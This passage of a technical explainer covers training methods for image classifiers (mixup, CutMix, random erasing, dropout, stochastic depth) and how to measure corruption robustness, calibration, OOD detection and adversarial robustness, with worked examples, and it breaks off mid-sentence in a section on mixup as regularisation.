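# Mixing, random erasing, dropout and stochastic depth: training image classifiers for robustness and reliable confidence

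## What these methods change during training

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to a class, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". Most are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose constants are fitted to labelled example images. A network can do very well on photographs like those it was fitted to and much worse on the same photographs with noise, blur or an object in the way. Its confidence in an answer may also be a poor guide to how often such answers are right. Researchers have proposed several changes to training that need little extra computation and address one or both problems, including mixing images, erasing parts of them, switching off units of the network at random (dropout) and skipping whole blocks of it at random (stochastic depth). All add randomness to training and leave the finished network the same size.

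### From pixels to probabilities

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. The most common is the rectifier (ReLU), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Each result is the output, or activation, of one unit, and the multipliers in the sums are the weights. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) built classifiers of up to 152 layers for ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The last layer of these networks produces 1,000 scores, one per class.

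The softmax function turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts the class with the largest probability, and people usually read that probability as the network's confidence. The formula doesn't guarantee that predictions with a probability of 0.9 are correct nine times in ten, because that depends on the training.

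Training needs a measure of how wrong a prediction is, and for classifiers the usual one is the cross-entropy loss:

$$\ell(p, y) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} y_k \log p_k$$

Here $y$ is the label written as a list with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, so the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct class. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. The loss reaches zero only at a probability of exactly 1, which softmax never gives, so higher confidence in the correct class keeps lowering the loss even after every answer is right. The formula also works when $y$ contains fractions, which methods that blend two labels use.

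At each gradient step in training, the computer takes a small batch of images, calculates how the average loss would change with each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Kaiming He and colleagues used batches of 256 images and up to 600,000 steps, enough to go through the training images about 120 times. Data augmentation makes use of this repetition by randomly altering the image, and sometimes its label, each time it appears.

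Without such measures, a large network can overfit, or learn peculiarities of the training images that do not carry over to new ones. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. They replaced 80% of the training labels with random ones and trained an 18-layer network for 200 passes through the data. By the end, the network misclassified under 1% of its training images, counting the random labels as correct, even though those labels had no relation to the images. Its error on test images with correct labels was 36.5% at its lowest during training and 73.9% at the end. Few real datasets have so many wrong labels, but the result suggests that a low training error may show only that a network has the capacity to fit its training data.

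### The residual block

Stochastic depth needs a particular kind of network. Adding more layers eventually stops helping, and overfitting is not the reason. He and colleagues found that a plain 34-layer network had a higher error than a plain 18-layer one on both ImageNet's training images and its validation images (28.54% against 27.94% on the validation images). The deeper network could in principle copy the shallower one and let the extra layers pass their input along unchanged, but gradient steps evidently did not reach that solution.

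Their remedy was to build "pass the input along" into the architecture. A residual block computes

$$y = F(x) + x$$

where $x$ is the block's input and $F$ is a short stack of two or three layers. The layers in $F$ now have to learn only a change to $x$. If no change is useful, driving their weights towards zero suffices, which is easier than assembling an exact copy of the input out of nonlinear layers. With these shortcuts the 34-layer network reached 25.03% error and the 18-layer one 27.88%. Where a block changes the size of its signal, the shortcut pads it with zeros or applies a linear map, so that the two terms can still be added.

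In a plain stack, removing a layer cuts the only path from image to answer. With the shortcut, if $F$ is temporarily removed from one block, the next block still receives $x$, in the right shape and with most of its content intact. In *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016) used this property to train with a random subset of blocks missing.

### Fitting the examples or their neighbourhood

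The quantity one would like to minimise is the expected risk, the average loss over every image the classifier might meet:

$$R(f) = \int \ell(f(x), y)\, dP(x, y)$$

Here $f$ is the network and $P$ the true distribution of images and labels. Nobody knows $P$. Ordinary training replaces it with the $n$ examples at hand and minimises the empirical risk:

$$R_{\text{emp}}(f) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

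This sum checks $f$ at $n$ points and nowhere else, so a network with enough weights can make it small by memorising the points. Chapelle, Weston and colleagues, in *Vicinal Risk Minimization*, proposed spreading each point out into a small cloud of plausible neighbours and averaging the loss over the cloud. In the general form that Zhang and colleagues later used, the vicinal risk is

$$R_{\text{vic}}(f) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \int \ell(f(\tilde{x}), \tilde{y})\, d\nu(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y} \mid x_i, y_i)$$

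where $\nu$ says how likely the altered pair $(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y})$ is as a neighbour of the original pair. Shrink every cloud to a single point and the empirical risk comes back. Nobody computes the integral in practice; training draws a fresh neighbour each time an example comes up, and over many passes the average takes care of itself.

The methods differ in the cloud they use around each training image $x_i$. Chapelle and colleagues mostly considered Gaussian noise, with the label held fixed. Erasing also keeps the label fixed, and its cloud consists of copies of the image with different parts covered. Mixup averages two images and their labels, so its cloud stretches along straight lines towards other training images, and the label changes along each line. *A Survey of Mix-based Data Augmentation* (2022) describes CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another, in the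 same form.

Early evidence for vicinal training was modest and came from very small problems. Chapelle and colleagues trained linear classifiers on breast-cancer records and averaged the results over 100 runs. With ten training examples, a standard method (the soft-margin support vector machine) had 11.1% error, while vicinal training had 9.6% when the width of each cloud was fitted to the density of the data around it. With 80 examples, the errors were 4.0% and 3.7%. Vicinal training helped more when examples were scarcer, as one would expect if the added neighbours stand in for missing data.

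A badly chosen transformation teaches the network something false, as when a handwritten 6 is turned upside down but keeps its label. *Automatic Data Augmentation via Invariance-Constrained Learning* (2022) makes the general point that unsuitable transformations make the augmented risk a poor estimate of the true risk, and that this bias can outweigh the benefit. But training data can be unrealistic and still help. Kukačka, Golkov and Cremers (2017) point out in *Regularization for Deep Learning* that oversampling rare classes makes the training distribution less faithful but sometimes improves the model. A pixel-by-pixel average of a dog and a lorry resembles no photograph, so only experiments can show whether training on it helps.

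### What each method alters

The methods are easiest to keep apart by the place where the randomness enters.

| What changes | Method | Label | Why it might help on altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Cutout, Random Erasing | Kept | The network has to find evidence in several parts of the object, so damage to one part costs less. |
| Input and label | mixup | Averaged with the same weights as the images | Outputs that vary smoothly between training images should move less when an input shifts a little. |
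| Input and label | CutMix | Shared by area | The network has to recognise classes from fragments, which is also what a partly hidden object offers. |
| Internal units | Dropout | Kept | No unit can count on another particular unit, so a corruption that upsets a few of them does less damage. |
| Blocks in use | Stochastic depth | Kept | Later blocks get practice with signals that earlier blocks have not fully processed, and may cope better with distorted ones. |

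AugMix blends an image with altered copies of itself, and PixMix blends it with artificial patterns. Both keep the label, so they belong in the first row. Label smoothing changes only the label, by moving a little of the target probability to the wrong classes.

The last column holds hypotheses, some better supported than others. For mixup, Zhang and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 networks at points between pairs of training images. The network trained with mixup less often predicted a class that belonged to neither image, and its output was less sensitive to small changes in the input. But mixup trains on such points, and fog or motion blur does not move one photograph towards another, so the result may not extend to those corruptions. The entry for stochastic depth is the most speculative. Huang and colleagues wanted to train very deep networks faster and with stronger gradients, and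 they attributed the lower test error partly to averaging over networks of many depths. They tested only on unaltered images, so they did not directly measure robustness to corruption.

### Why augmentation and regularisation blur together

Regularisation once meant adding a penalty to the loss, usually on large weights. Kukačka and colleagues define it more broadly, as any supplementary technique meant to make a model do better on the test set. By that definition, every method in the table is a form of regularisation, including data augmentation. It is difficult to separate data augmentation from other kinds of regularisation, because changing the data can have the same effect as penalising the weights.

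For a linear model this is a short calculation. Take $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ with squared error as the loss, and add Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ of variance $\sigma^2$ to each coordinate of the input. Averaged over the noise, the loss on one example is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[(w \cdot (x_i + \varepsilon) + b - y_i)^2\big] = (w \cdot x_i + b - y_i)^2 + \sigma^2 \lVert w \rVert^2$$

since the cross term averages to zero. The right-hand side is ridge regression, the textbook example of a weight penalty, and Chapelle and colleagues presented it as a special case of vicinal risk. *Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* (2025) includes a proof of the general version for linear models. Any random transformation that keeps the label gives the ordinary loss on the average altered input plus a penalty, and the penalty is heaviest in the directions in which the transformation scatters the inputs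 most. Suppose the transformation sets individual pixels to zero at random. One can describe that as erasing very small patches, or as dropout on the input layer, and the mathematics is the same under either name.

No such exact identity holds for deep networks with cross-entropy loss, though approximate ones exist. In *Dropout as data augmentation*, Bouthillier, Konda and colleagues (2015) ran dropout on an image and recorded the resulting activations. They then used gradient descent to find an altered image that produced nearly the same activations with dropout off. Training on these altered images without dropout gave about the same error as dropout on handwritten digits, and slightly lower error on CIFAR-10. The networks had only two hidden layers. The researchers argued that in deeper networks a single altered image is unlikely to reproduce the noise in every layer, and they did not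 test larger networks.

Surveys classify the same methods differently. Kukačka and colleagues list dropout and stochastic depth as random transformations of hidden features, in the same table as input noise, but acknowledge that such methods also count as part of the architecture. In *Regularisation in neural networks*, Opperman, Bosman and Malan (2026) put mixup under data and dropout under architecture.

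Hernández-García and König (2018), in *Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization*, argued for keeping augmentation distinct from explicit regularisers such as dropout and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They argued that these regularisers restrict what a network can represent, whereas augmentation adds information about which changes to an image do not matter. They trained three architectures on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (the same kind of images in 100 classes) and ImageNet. Compared with using neither augmentation nor explicit regularisation, weight decay with dropout raised accuracy by 3.0% on average, flipping and slightly shifting the images raised it by 8.5%, and combining all of these raised it by 7.9%. Results varied by several points from case to case, so the small drop from 8.5 to 7.9 means little. The average for weight decay with dropout also omits a wide residual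 network on ImageNet, where the pair lowered accuracy by about 6%. Because dropout was always used with weight decay, the experiment does not isolate the effect of dropout. The results do suggest that regularisers overlap, and that a second one may add much less than it would by itself.

Constraining a model usually lowers its variance (how much the fitted model depends on which examples it was trained on) but raises its bias (systematic error). *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation* (2026) analyses a simplified model, a regression on random features, and finds that augmentation of realistic strength lowers variance while leaving bias nearly unchanged. Bias rose markedly only when augmentation was unrealistically strong. It is unclear how far this theoretical result carries over to deep classifiers.

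None of these labels guarantees a benefit. Opperman and colleagues tested nine techniques on ten datasets, half of them image datasets, with 15 training runs per setting. Dropout gave a significant improvement on two of the ten, and several techniques made results worse on some datasets. Their networks were small and they did not test mixing, erasing or stochastic depth, so the results are more a reason to avoid adding regularisers by habit than a basis for judging the methods in the table.

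### Random in training, fixed at test

Almost all of this randomness disappears once training ends. Test images are not mixed or partly erased, every unit is active, and every block runs. Dropout and stochastic depth also rescale signals by a constant, either during training or afterwards, so that their typical size is the same in both phases. With the randomness off, the classifier gives the same prediction each time for the same image, and it takes no more computation to run than one trained without these methods.

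Software usually handles the change from training to testing with a switch, which can be left in the wrong position. PyTorch's *stochastic_depth* function, for instance, has a "training" flag that defaults to true, so code that calls the function directly and omits the flag will keep skipping blocks at test time. In a training log, the training loss can be higher than the loss on clean test images without anything being wrong, because it is computed on erased or blended images, or with parts of the network missing.

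Image alterations and dropout are sometimes used at test time too. Hernández-García and König averaged each test prediction over ten lightly altered copies of the image, which slightly improved accuracy. Leaving dropout on at test time and comparing the predictions from repeated runs can estimate uncertainty, but it requires running the network several times per image.

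## Choosing the failures to guard against and measuring them

A change to training can make a classifier much better on one kind of altered image and worse on another. In *An Empirical Evaluation on Robustness and Uncertainty of Regularization Methods*, Chun, Oh and colleagues (2019) trained a large network on CIFAR-100 with Cutout, which covers a square of each training image. Error on test images with a black square in the middle fell from 72% to 27%, but error on images with noise, blur and similar damage rose from 45% to 52%. Calling that network "more robust" or "less robust" would leave out one of these results, so anyone comparing training methods has to decide which failures matter and test for each one.

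| Failure | Test images | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Ordinary images plus noise, blur, weather effects or compression | Error, often as mCE |
| Occlusion | Ordinary images with a part covered | Error |
| Natural shift | New photographs, paintings or sketches of known classes | Error |
| Adversarial attack | Images altered on purpose to cause a mistake | Error under a named attack |
| Poor calibration | Any labelled images, clean or altered | ECE |
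| Unfamiliar input | Images that belong to none of the classes | OOD detection error |

When an image comes from an unknown class, none of the classifier's labels is correct, so the most it can do is give the image low confidence. Many papers also use "out-of-distribution" (OOD) for corrupted or redrawn images of known classes, so a claim about "OOD robustness" may have nothing to do with detecting images from unknown classes.

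### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

The usual test of corruption robustness is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 corruptions to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
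- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption comes at five severities, which makes 75 corrupted copies of the validation set. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same corruptions to the 10,000 test images of each CIFAR set.

Some corruptions are much harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divided a classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If $E_{s,c}$ is the error on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

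$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

and the mCE is the average of the 15 values. Here is the calculation for two corruptions, with invented errors:

| Corruption | Classifier's error at severities 1 to 5 (%) | AlexNet's error (%) | CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 32, 45, 60, 75, 88 (sum 300) | 62, 72, 80, 90, 96 (sum 400) | 75% |
| Brightness | 25, 27, 30, 33, 35 (sum 150) | 46, 52, 60, 68, 74 (sum 300) | 50% |

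The mCE is (75 + 50) / 2 = 62.5%. The classifier's average error is 45%, so the mCE is not the percentage of images it gets wrong.

An mCE is hard to interpret without the clean error, because a classifier can lower its mCE just by being more accurate on everything. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also defined a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error first. Suppose the clean errors above are 24% for the classifier and 44% for AlexNet. Noise then adds 36 points to both, a ratio of 100%, while brightness adds 6 points to the classifier's error and 16 to AlexNet's, a ratio of 37.5%. The relative mCE is the average of the two ratios, about 69%. ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, had a clean error of 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%, and an mCE of 76.7%. Its relative mCE was 105%, meaning that corruption raised its error slightly more than it raised AlexNet's.

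Figures from different papers may not be comparable. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) mentions that researchers have prepared ImageNet-C in slightly different ways, and it uses AlexNet reference errors from another paper. On CIFAR-100-C, Chun and colleagues took a plain average of the errors, although one of their tables labels it mCE.

### How much ImageNet-C is still worth

ImageNet-C is still widely used, and *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) calls it a standard benchmark. The main objection to it applies to models trained on huge collections of web images. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that these collections already contain blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures, so a good score may show only that the training data included similar corruptions. They designed six artificial distortions that should be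 rare on the web, such as rebuilding an image as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers. In a 16-class test, one large model correctly classified 99.8% of clean images, but only 45.2% of the mosaics and 24.6% of the stickered images. After further training on the distortions, it reached 80.6% and 67.4%, which shows that the distorted images still contained much of the information needed to classify them.

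The objection is weak for a classifier trained only on ImageNet photographs, where the worry is that the training method resembles the test. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) found that networks trained with recent augmentations did significantly worse on ImageNet-C-bar, a test set of corruptions chosen to look unlike those in ImageNet-C. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared mixup with TrivialAugment, which applies one randomly chosen transformation to each image. TrivialAugment had the lower mCE on ImageNet-C (70.3% against 71.7%) but the higher one on ImageNet-C-bar (75.5% against 71.4%). Its transformations include changes of brightness and contrast, which are also ImageNet-C corruptions. That overlap may explain part of the reversal, though Yang and colleagues did not test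 this.

The steps between severity levels are also uneven, as Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) found in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* by measuring how far each level moves an image from the original. Severity 3 of one corruption can distort an image much more than severity 3 of another. At severity 5, the highest level, the object may no longer be visible, so *SwordBench* (2026) leaves that level out.

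*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compared performance on synthetic and real corruptions in semantic segmentation, the task of assigning a class to every pixel. Average performance on synthetic corruptions correlated strongly with average performance in real conditions. Synthetic snow was also a good guide to real snow, but fog and brightness correlated only weakly with their real counterparts. The synthetic average therefore seems a reasonable way to screen models, but someone building a system for foggy roads needs to test it on photographs of real fog.

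Several newer tests are designed to be more realistic. ImageNet-3DCC, as described in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025), uses the depth of the scene, so that blur, for instance, can vary with distance. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to produce 14 changes of style or weather at graded strengths, and tested more than 40 classifiers. The ranking of the classifiers changed with the type and strength of the shift. Image generators sometimes turn the object into something else, so CNS-Bench uses a filter to remove those images. On a hand-labelled sample, the filter caught 88% of these failures and wrongly discarded 12% of the good images.

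### Hidden objects and new renditions

To test robustness to occlusion, Chun and colleagues covered the centre of each test image with a black square half as wide as the image, hiding a quarter of the picture. Cutout trains a network on very similar squares, so a more demanding test would also vary the position of the covered area and what fills it.

Natural shifts need new images. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey, lists three sets that complement the corruption tests:

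- ImageNet-R has about 30,000 paintings, cartoons, embroideries and other renditions from 200 ImageNet classes.
- ImageNet-Sketch has sketches of all 1,000 classes, which remove most texture and colour.
- ImageNet-A has 7,500 unaltered images that commonly fool standard ResNets, according to *Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation* (2026). A ResNet's low score there partly reflects how people chose the images.

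Accuracy on ImageNet-R's 200 classes is not directly comparable with accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000, because choosing among fewer classes is easier. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) therefore uses ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes as the clean baseline, and restricts predictions to those classes on both sets.

### Calibration and OOD detection

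To compute the ECE, one sorts predictions into $M$ groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n} \,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

where $n_m$ of the $n$ predictions fall in group $m$. Take 100 invented predictions in three groups:

| Predictions | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of predictions |
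|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.045 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.07, or 7%. The 20 least confident predictions were right more often than their confidence implied, and this underconfidence raises the ECE just as overconfidence does. The ECE also depends on how the predictions are grouped (Chun and colleagues used 20 groups), so comparisons should use the same grouping.

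A low ECE does not make a classifier accurate or its confidence informative. A classifier that is right 60% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.6 has an ECE of zero, yet its confidence can't separate correct answers from wrong ones. Accuracy and calibration can also change independently. In *The Impact of CutMix on Reliability and Robustness in Semantic Segmentation*, Landgraf and Ulrich (2026) report one model whose segmentation accuracy was 0.743 with and without CutMix, while its ECE fell from 0.033 to 0.027 with CutMix. Temperature scaling, a correction fitted after training, can change the ECE without changing any predicted class, so a fair comparison applies it to all the models or none. A fair comparison also measures ECE on corrupted images, where overconfidence can become more visible, as *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) points out.

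The simplest OOD detector flags every image whose highest class probability falls below a threshold $t$. It can err by flagging an ordinary image or by accepting an unfamiliar one. The usual detection error gives the two mistakes equal weight:

$$\text{detection error} = \min_t \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[P_{\text{in}}(\text{conf} < t) + P_{\text{out}}(\text{conf} \ge t)\bigr]$$

If the best threshold flags 10% of ordinary images and misses 20% of unfamiliar ones, the detection error is their average, 15%. Guessing gives 50%. Chun and colleagues averaged this error over seven sets of unfamiliar images, five made from photographs and two of random noise, and used the best threshold for each training method. This makes the results somewhat better than they would be in deployment, where the threshold must be set before anyone knows what unfamiliar images will appear.

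### Adversarial attacks and gradient masking

Corruption robustness is a classifier's average performance on images altered without regard to that classifier. Adversarial robustness is its performance under the worst alteration within a size limit, usually a limit $\varepsilon$ on the change to any pixel value. Researchers can't try every alteration, so they use attacks that search for a harmful one.

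The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. It computes how the loss changes with each pixel value and moves every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x\, \ell(f(x), y)\bigr)$$

Chun and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 8/255$, about 3% of the range from black to white. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

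$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\bigl(x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x\, \ell(f(x_t), y))\bigr)$$

Here $\Pi_\varepsilon$ clips each pixel value to within $\varepsilon$ of the original. Because PGD takes several short steps, it can follow a curved loss where one long step would overshoot. AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as correct only if the classifier withstands all of them. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically. The third searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted class, and the fourth tries changing random square patches of pixels without using gradients.

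An attack that fails may have missed harmful alterations that exist. In gradient masking, this happens because the model's gradients are useless to the attacker. It is easy to produce deliberately by multiplying all of a trained network's scores by 1,000. The largest score stays the largest, so the network's prediction for every possible image is unchanged and it is exactly as easy to fool as before. But softmax now gives the correct class a probability that the computer rounds to 1, so the computed gradient is zero and FGSM leaves the image unchanged. PGD on the same loss also fails. An attack that needs no gradients, or one that works on the scores before softmax, may still succeed.

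Training methods can accidentally cause milder forms of the same problem. A few checks help expose it. PGD should do at least as much damage as FGSM, a gradient-free attack should not beat a gradient-based one, and error should approach 100% as the size limit grows very large. An FGSM result alone is weak evidence of robustness. Adversarial logit pairing, for example, is a defence that trains a network to give similar scores to an image and its attacked copy. It cut FGSM error from 84% to 51% in Chun and colleagues' experiment, but Hendrycks and Dietterich noted in the same year that other researchers had already bypassed it on large-scale classifiers.

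### A fair comparison

The baseline should be tuned as carefully as the new method. In *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing*, Siedel, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested a version of Random Erasing that lowers the label's confidence as it erases more of the image. They tuned how often and how much to erase for both the standard method and their own, then used the best values for each. If they had left the standard method at its defaults, part of any gain might have come from the tuning.

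Results also vary with the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the images. Siedel and colleagues trained each network five times. When they added label smoothing to TrivialAugment on CIFAR-100, average accuracy on corrupted images rose from 62.55% to 63.31%, but the standard deviations were 0.64 and 0.46 points, so they treated the gain as little more than chance. Measuring corruption robustness can take more runs than measuring clean accuracy. On TinyImageNet, a smaller relative of ImageNet, the standard deviation was about 2 points on corrupted images in some of their settings, but never above 0.7 points on clean images.

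Anyone who tunes a method on the test corruptions will overestimate its benefit. Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra corruptions for tuning (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) and advise against training on the main 15. *BIRD* (2025) reverses the split, training networks to withstand the main 15 and keeping the extra four for the final test. Neither split fully separates tuning from testing, because Gaussian blur is similar to defocus blur, one of the main 15. A set such as ImageNet-C-bar gives a stricter check.

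Finally, results need breaking down by type of corruption. Chun and colleagues trained one CIFAR-100 network with Gaussian noise added to its images, and its average error on corrupted images fell by 3 points:

| Test images | Error without added noise | Error with added noise |
|---|---|---|
| All corruptions | 45.11% | 42.01% |
| Noise | 74.62% | 54.63% |
| Blur | 46.77% | 48.42% |
| Weather | 30.66% | 31.54% |
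| Digital | 38.65% | 38.48% |
| Clean | 16.45% | 19.49% |

The whole gain came from noise, and Gaussian noise is itself one of the test corruptions. Blur and weather errors rose slightly, by amounts that could be chance, and clean error rose by 3 points. Calibration and OOD detection also worsened, with ECE rising from 8.0% to 9.8% and detection error from 18% to 25%. For a camera whose pictures are often blurred but seldom noisy, the network with the better average would probably be the worse choice. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a test for models that take both images and text, therefore also reports the largest accuracy drop caused by any of its 42 graded corruptions at low severity.

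## Mixing two images and their labels: mixup and CutMix

Mixup blends two images, and CutMix pastes part of one image into the other. Both methods split the label between the two images' classes, and each takes only a few lines of code.

### How mixup makes a training example

Mixup takes two training examples, $(x_A, y_A)$ and $(x_B, y_B)$, draws a random weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and computes

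$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_A + (1-\lambda)\, x_B, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_A + (1-\lambda)\, y_B$$

Suppose A is a cat, B is a dog and $\lambda$ is 0.7. A pixel with brightness 200 in the cat picture and 100 in the dog picture becomes 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 170, and the label becomes 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. The cross-entropy loss on this example is

$$\ell = -0.7 \log p_{\text{cat}} - 0.3 \log p_{\text{dog}}$$

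| Predicted cat | Predicted dog | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.39 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The lowest possible loss on this mix is about 0.61 nats (the unit for losses computed with natural logarithms), reached when the prediction matches the label exactly. Raising the confidence in "cat" above 0.7 increases the loss, whereas on an ordinary image more confidence in the correct class always lowers it. If all values of $\lambda$ are equally likely, the lowest possible loss on pairs from different classes averages 0.5 nats, so if the training loss of a mixup run levels off near that value, it may have little room left to fall.

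In practice, the code shuffles a copy of each batch and blends it with the original. Zhang and colleagues found that this worked as well as loading two separate batches, and that mixing three or more images did not improve results further.

"mixup: Beyond Empirical Risk Minimization" also tests whether the labels need mixing. An 18-layer network was trained on CIFAR-10 with two strengths of weight decay per method, and the errors given here are the better of the two results. The error was 5.18% with ordinary training and 4.24% with mixup. Blending the images but keeping only the label of the dominant one gave 5.17%, no real improvement. Label smoothing alone gave 5.02%, and blended images with smoothed labels gave 4.98%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from mixing the labels in the same proportions as the images.

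In the same experiment, mixup did better with the weaker weight decay and ordinary training did better with the stronger, so someone who adds mixup to an already tuned recipe should tune the weight decay again.

### What alpha changes

The weight $\lambda$ comes from the distribution $\text{Beta}(\alpha, \alpha)$, whose density is proportional to $\lambda^{\alpha-1}(1-\lambda)^{\alpha-1}$. The setting $\alpha$ controls how evenly the two images usually mix:

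| $\alpha$ | Mixes with under 5% of one image | Mixes between 30:70 and 70:30 | Average share of the weaker image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 58% | 13% | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| 8 | almost none | 90% | 40% |

When $\alpha$ is 0.2, most training images are nearly untouched and a few are heavy blends. When $\alpha$ is 1, every mixing weight is equally likely. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, mixup becomes ordinary training.

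The best $\alpha$ depends on the task. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues improved results with values between 0.1 and 0.4, while larger values made the network underfit. They used 1 on the CIFAR datasets. In their test with 80% random labels, 32 worked best of the values they tried, cutting the error at the end of training from 73.9% to 30.9%. A wrong label is presumably harder to memorise when the image never appears twice in the same blend.

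Small networks may lack the capacity to benefit from mixup. On a set of spoken commands, mixup with $\alpha = 0.2$ lowered the test error of the fairly large VGG-11 from 4.6% to 3.4%, but raised that of the much smaller LeNet from 10.3% to 11.3%. The benefit also depends on training time. A 50-layer residual network on ImageNet gained 0.2 points from mixup after 90 passes through the data and 1.5 points after 200.

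### How CutMix makes a training example

Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, argued that mixup's blends look unnatural and that covering part of an image, as Cutout does, wastes pixels that could teach the network something. They filled the gap with part of another image instead:

$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x_A + (1 - M) \odot x_B, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_A + (1-\lambda)\, y_B$$

The mask $M$ is 1 where image A stays and 0 inside the patch, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The procedure has four steps:

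1. Draw $\lambda$ from $\text{Beta}(\alpha, \alpha)$. Yun and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$.
2. Give the patch the width $W\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ and the height $H\sqrt{1-\lambda}$, where $W$ and $H$ are those of the image, so that it covers a share $1-\lambda$ of the area.
3. Choose a random centre and copy into the patch the pixels at the same place in image B.
4. Divide the label by area.

With $\lambda = 0.75$ and a 224 by 224 pixel image, each side of the patch is $224 \times \sqrt{0.25} = 112$ pixels. The patch covers a quarter of the image, so class B gets a quarter of the label.

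When a patch is centred near the border, the code cuts off the part that falls outside the image. If the centre lies in a corner, only a 56 by 56 square remains. That is 6.25% of the image, but the original weight would still give class B 25% of the label. The code therefore has to recompute $\lambda$ from the visible patch, which gives 0.9375 here. MosaicML mentions in its training software documentation that the pasted area can differ from the sampled one for this reason. With centres spread evenly over the image, three in four patches of this size cross the border, and the visible part covers 19% of the image on average instead of 25%.

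### The original results and two variants

Yun and colleagues compared the methods on ImageNet, using a 50-layer residual network and 300 passes through the data. The clean error was 23.68% with ordinary training, 22.93% with Cutout, 22.58% with mixup and 21.40% with CutMix. On CIFAR-100, a larger network's error fell from 16.45% to 15.63% with mixup and 14.47% with CutMix. They reported the best result each method reached during training, so every error figure is slightly too low. These results explain why the methods caught on, but training recipes have changed a lot since.

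The same ImageNet networks also served as starting points for an object detector. On the Pascal VOC test, the detector scored 75.6 when it started from the ordinary network, 73.9 from the mixup network and 76.7 from the CutMix network. A better classifier was not always a better starting point for locating objects, perhaps because a mixup blend shows two objects in the same place.

*Manifold mixup* averages the activations of two images at a randomly chosen layer instead of their pixels. It aims for smoother boundaries between classes inside the network, according to *InstructMixup* (Islam, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026). In Yun and colleagues' ImageNet comparison, its error was 22.50%, practically the same as ordinary mixup's. FMix cuts and pastes like CutMix but replaces the rectangle with irregular shapes made by filtering random noise.

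### Mixup as a penalty on slopes

Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020) showed in *On Mixup Regularization* that mixup, like input noise, has much the same effect as adding a penalty to the loss.

The first step is exact. Call the larger of the two weights $\theta$. It always lies between 0.5 and 1, and its average is $\bar{\theta}$. Training with mixup is the same as training on the altered examples

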